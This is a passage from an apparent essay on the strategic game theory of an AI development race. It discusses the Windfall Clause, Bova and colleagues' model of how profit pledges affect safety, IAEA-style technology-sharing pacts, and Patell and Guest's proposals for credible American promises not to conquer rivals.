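A rival deciding whether to wait has to consider what the winner will do to it if it loses the race. In the three-move game, waiting was worth 0 because nothing happened to a rival that waited. Suppose instead that the rival thinks waiting gives the punisher an even chance of dominating it, and that being dominated would lose it 8 points. Waiting is then worth −4, which is worse than the −3 the rival gets if it launches and the punisher retaliates, so it launches even though it is certain to be punished.

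The punisher could threaten something worse than −4, if it has anything worse. Otherwise it has to make waiting more attractive by promising to share the prize or to leave the loser alone.

### A promise to share the winnings

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI firms sign a binding contract to donate part of any extraordinary profits for the common good. They suggest a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1 percent of the world's economic output, currently more than $1 trillion. A firm would never donate more than half of any additional dollar of profit. They expect firms to sign because such profits are unlikely, so the promise costs little now and improves relations with employees, the public and governments. Firms need to sign early, because the promise becomes expensive once they can see a windfall coming.

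O’Keefe and colleagues wanted mainly to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show that the promise could also make the race safer. They add two quantities to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner donates a share τ of the prize, and w measures how bad a firm finds it, compared with a disaster, that the money goes to those causes. At w = 0, a firm values the donation as much as winning the money itself. Firms then behave as if the enmity between them were

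e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

The more the winner gives away, the less a firm gains by winning. In the two-team example with e = 0.75, the chance of disaster was 33 percent. A pledge of 39 percent of the prize would eliminate that risk if w were 0.2.

A firm that already knows it is ahead may still want to sign. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6 without the clause, and w is 0.4. If every firm pledges about 53 percent of the prize, the leader can be completely safe without losing its place. Because it values donated money at 60 percent of money it keeps, its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79. In general, some pledge benefits such a leader as long as w is no more than 1/(1 + s), where s is the safety level it would have chosen without the clause. A leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway gains nothing by signing.

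Bova and colleagues also find that firms become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous. Their clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to fear being the only one bound. But any one firm can then block it by refusing to sign. If a clause instead bound its signatories even when competitors refused to sign, investors might prefer the firms that had promised nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash, so that new investors could have first claim on the profits.

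It is less certain that the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw during the race, because they would rather have the clause than not. After the race, the winner has already benefited from everyone's caution and would be better off keeping the money. To avoid paying, it might move its profits to a subsidiary or sell the system to a firm that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues think that a well-written contract could prevent much of this, as long as the winner was still subject to the courts.

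The donation might also do little for a rival state. In Tan's model, the winner has to give nearly half the prize directly to the loser. Half of a company's profits, spent on good causes around the world, would be worth much less to a government worried about its own survival.

A leader could make its promise easier to believe by fulfilling it gradually during the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, but when the rewards for coming first are high, it works only for some sizes of gap between the two. If the leader stopped sharing, the laggard could go back to the forbidden technology, but it loses this leverage once it has lost the race.

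But the leader should be careful about what it shares. In an example from Stafford and colleagues with an enmity of 0.3, two states always use the most powerful version they can build if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can both hold back at first and use only a less powerful version if the laggard catches up. Safety research that lowered the chance per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

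### A promise not to conquer

Patell and Guest study a different promise, which they call restraint. The United States would commit not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. They want to prevent a frightened government from starting a war while it still can, but the same promise could also reassure a government thinking of launching early.

They identify two obstacles to making a lasting promise. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is vastly stronger. A sum of money or loss of reputation that matters today may seem trivial by then. The second, the type shift problem, is that even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders are replaced and power may change the people who hold it.

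In the model, a state that wants dominance keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as dominance is worth. Public pledges alone probably can't make the loss that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have little influence over a state that no longer needed them. Spending a lot of money to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive state would be just as willing to spend it. Such a state gains even more than a peaceful one by avoiding an attack until it is ready.

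A deposit works better, because the United States would lose it only by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping many AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. As with Tan's deposit, though, the winner might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest also think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to this today.

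A state could instead try to make conquest impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Other countries would also have to verify that the state had no secret unrestricted system, and that its restricted systems weren't helping to build an unrestricted successor.

Milder measures might still be enough, because a rival doesn't need to be certain that it is safe. Suppose a rival would lose 20 points in a war now and 100 if the United States later conquered it. It prefers war if it puts the chance of conquest above 20 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance that AI will give the United States the power to conquer it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use that power, the chance of conquest is 30 percent. Measures that lowered the 60 percent to 35 percent would reduce the chance of conquest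 to 17.5 percent, and the rival would hold back. Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, including steady diplomacy, a larger role for Congress in decisions to use force, and a written rule that American AI systems should respect the sovereignty of other countries. The promise may also only need to last until the rival catches up.

A promise of restraint can conflict with a threat to punish early launches. If American AI systems refused to violate another country's sovereignty, the United States couldn't use them to sabotage a launch there. The same is true of another proposal, a weapon designed to fire only after an attack. The promise would therefore need an exception for premature launches, and a punisher with bad intentions could misuse it by calling any project it disliked a launch. The rival would have more reason to believe the promise if someone other than the punisher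 decided which launches were premature.
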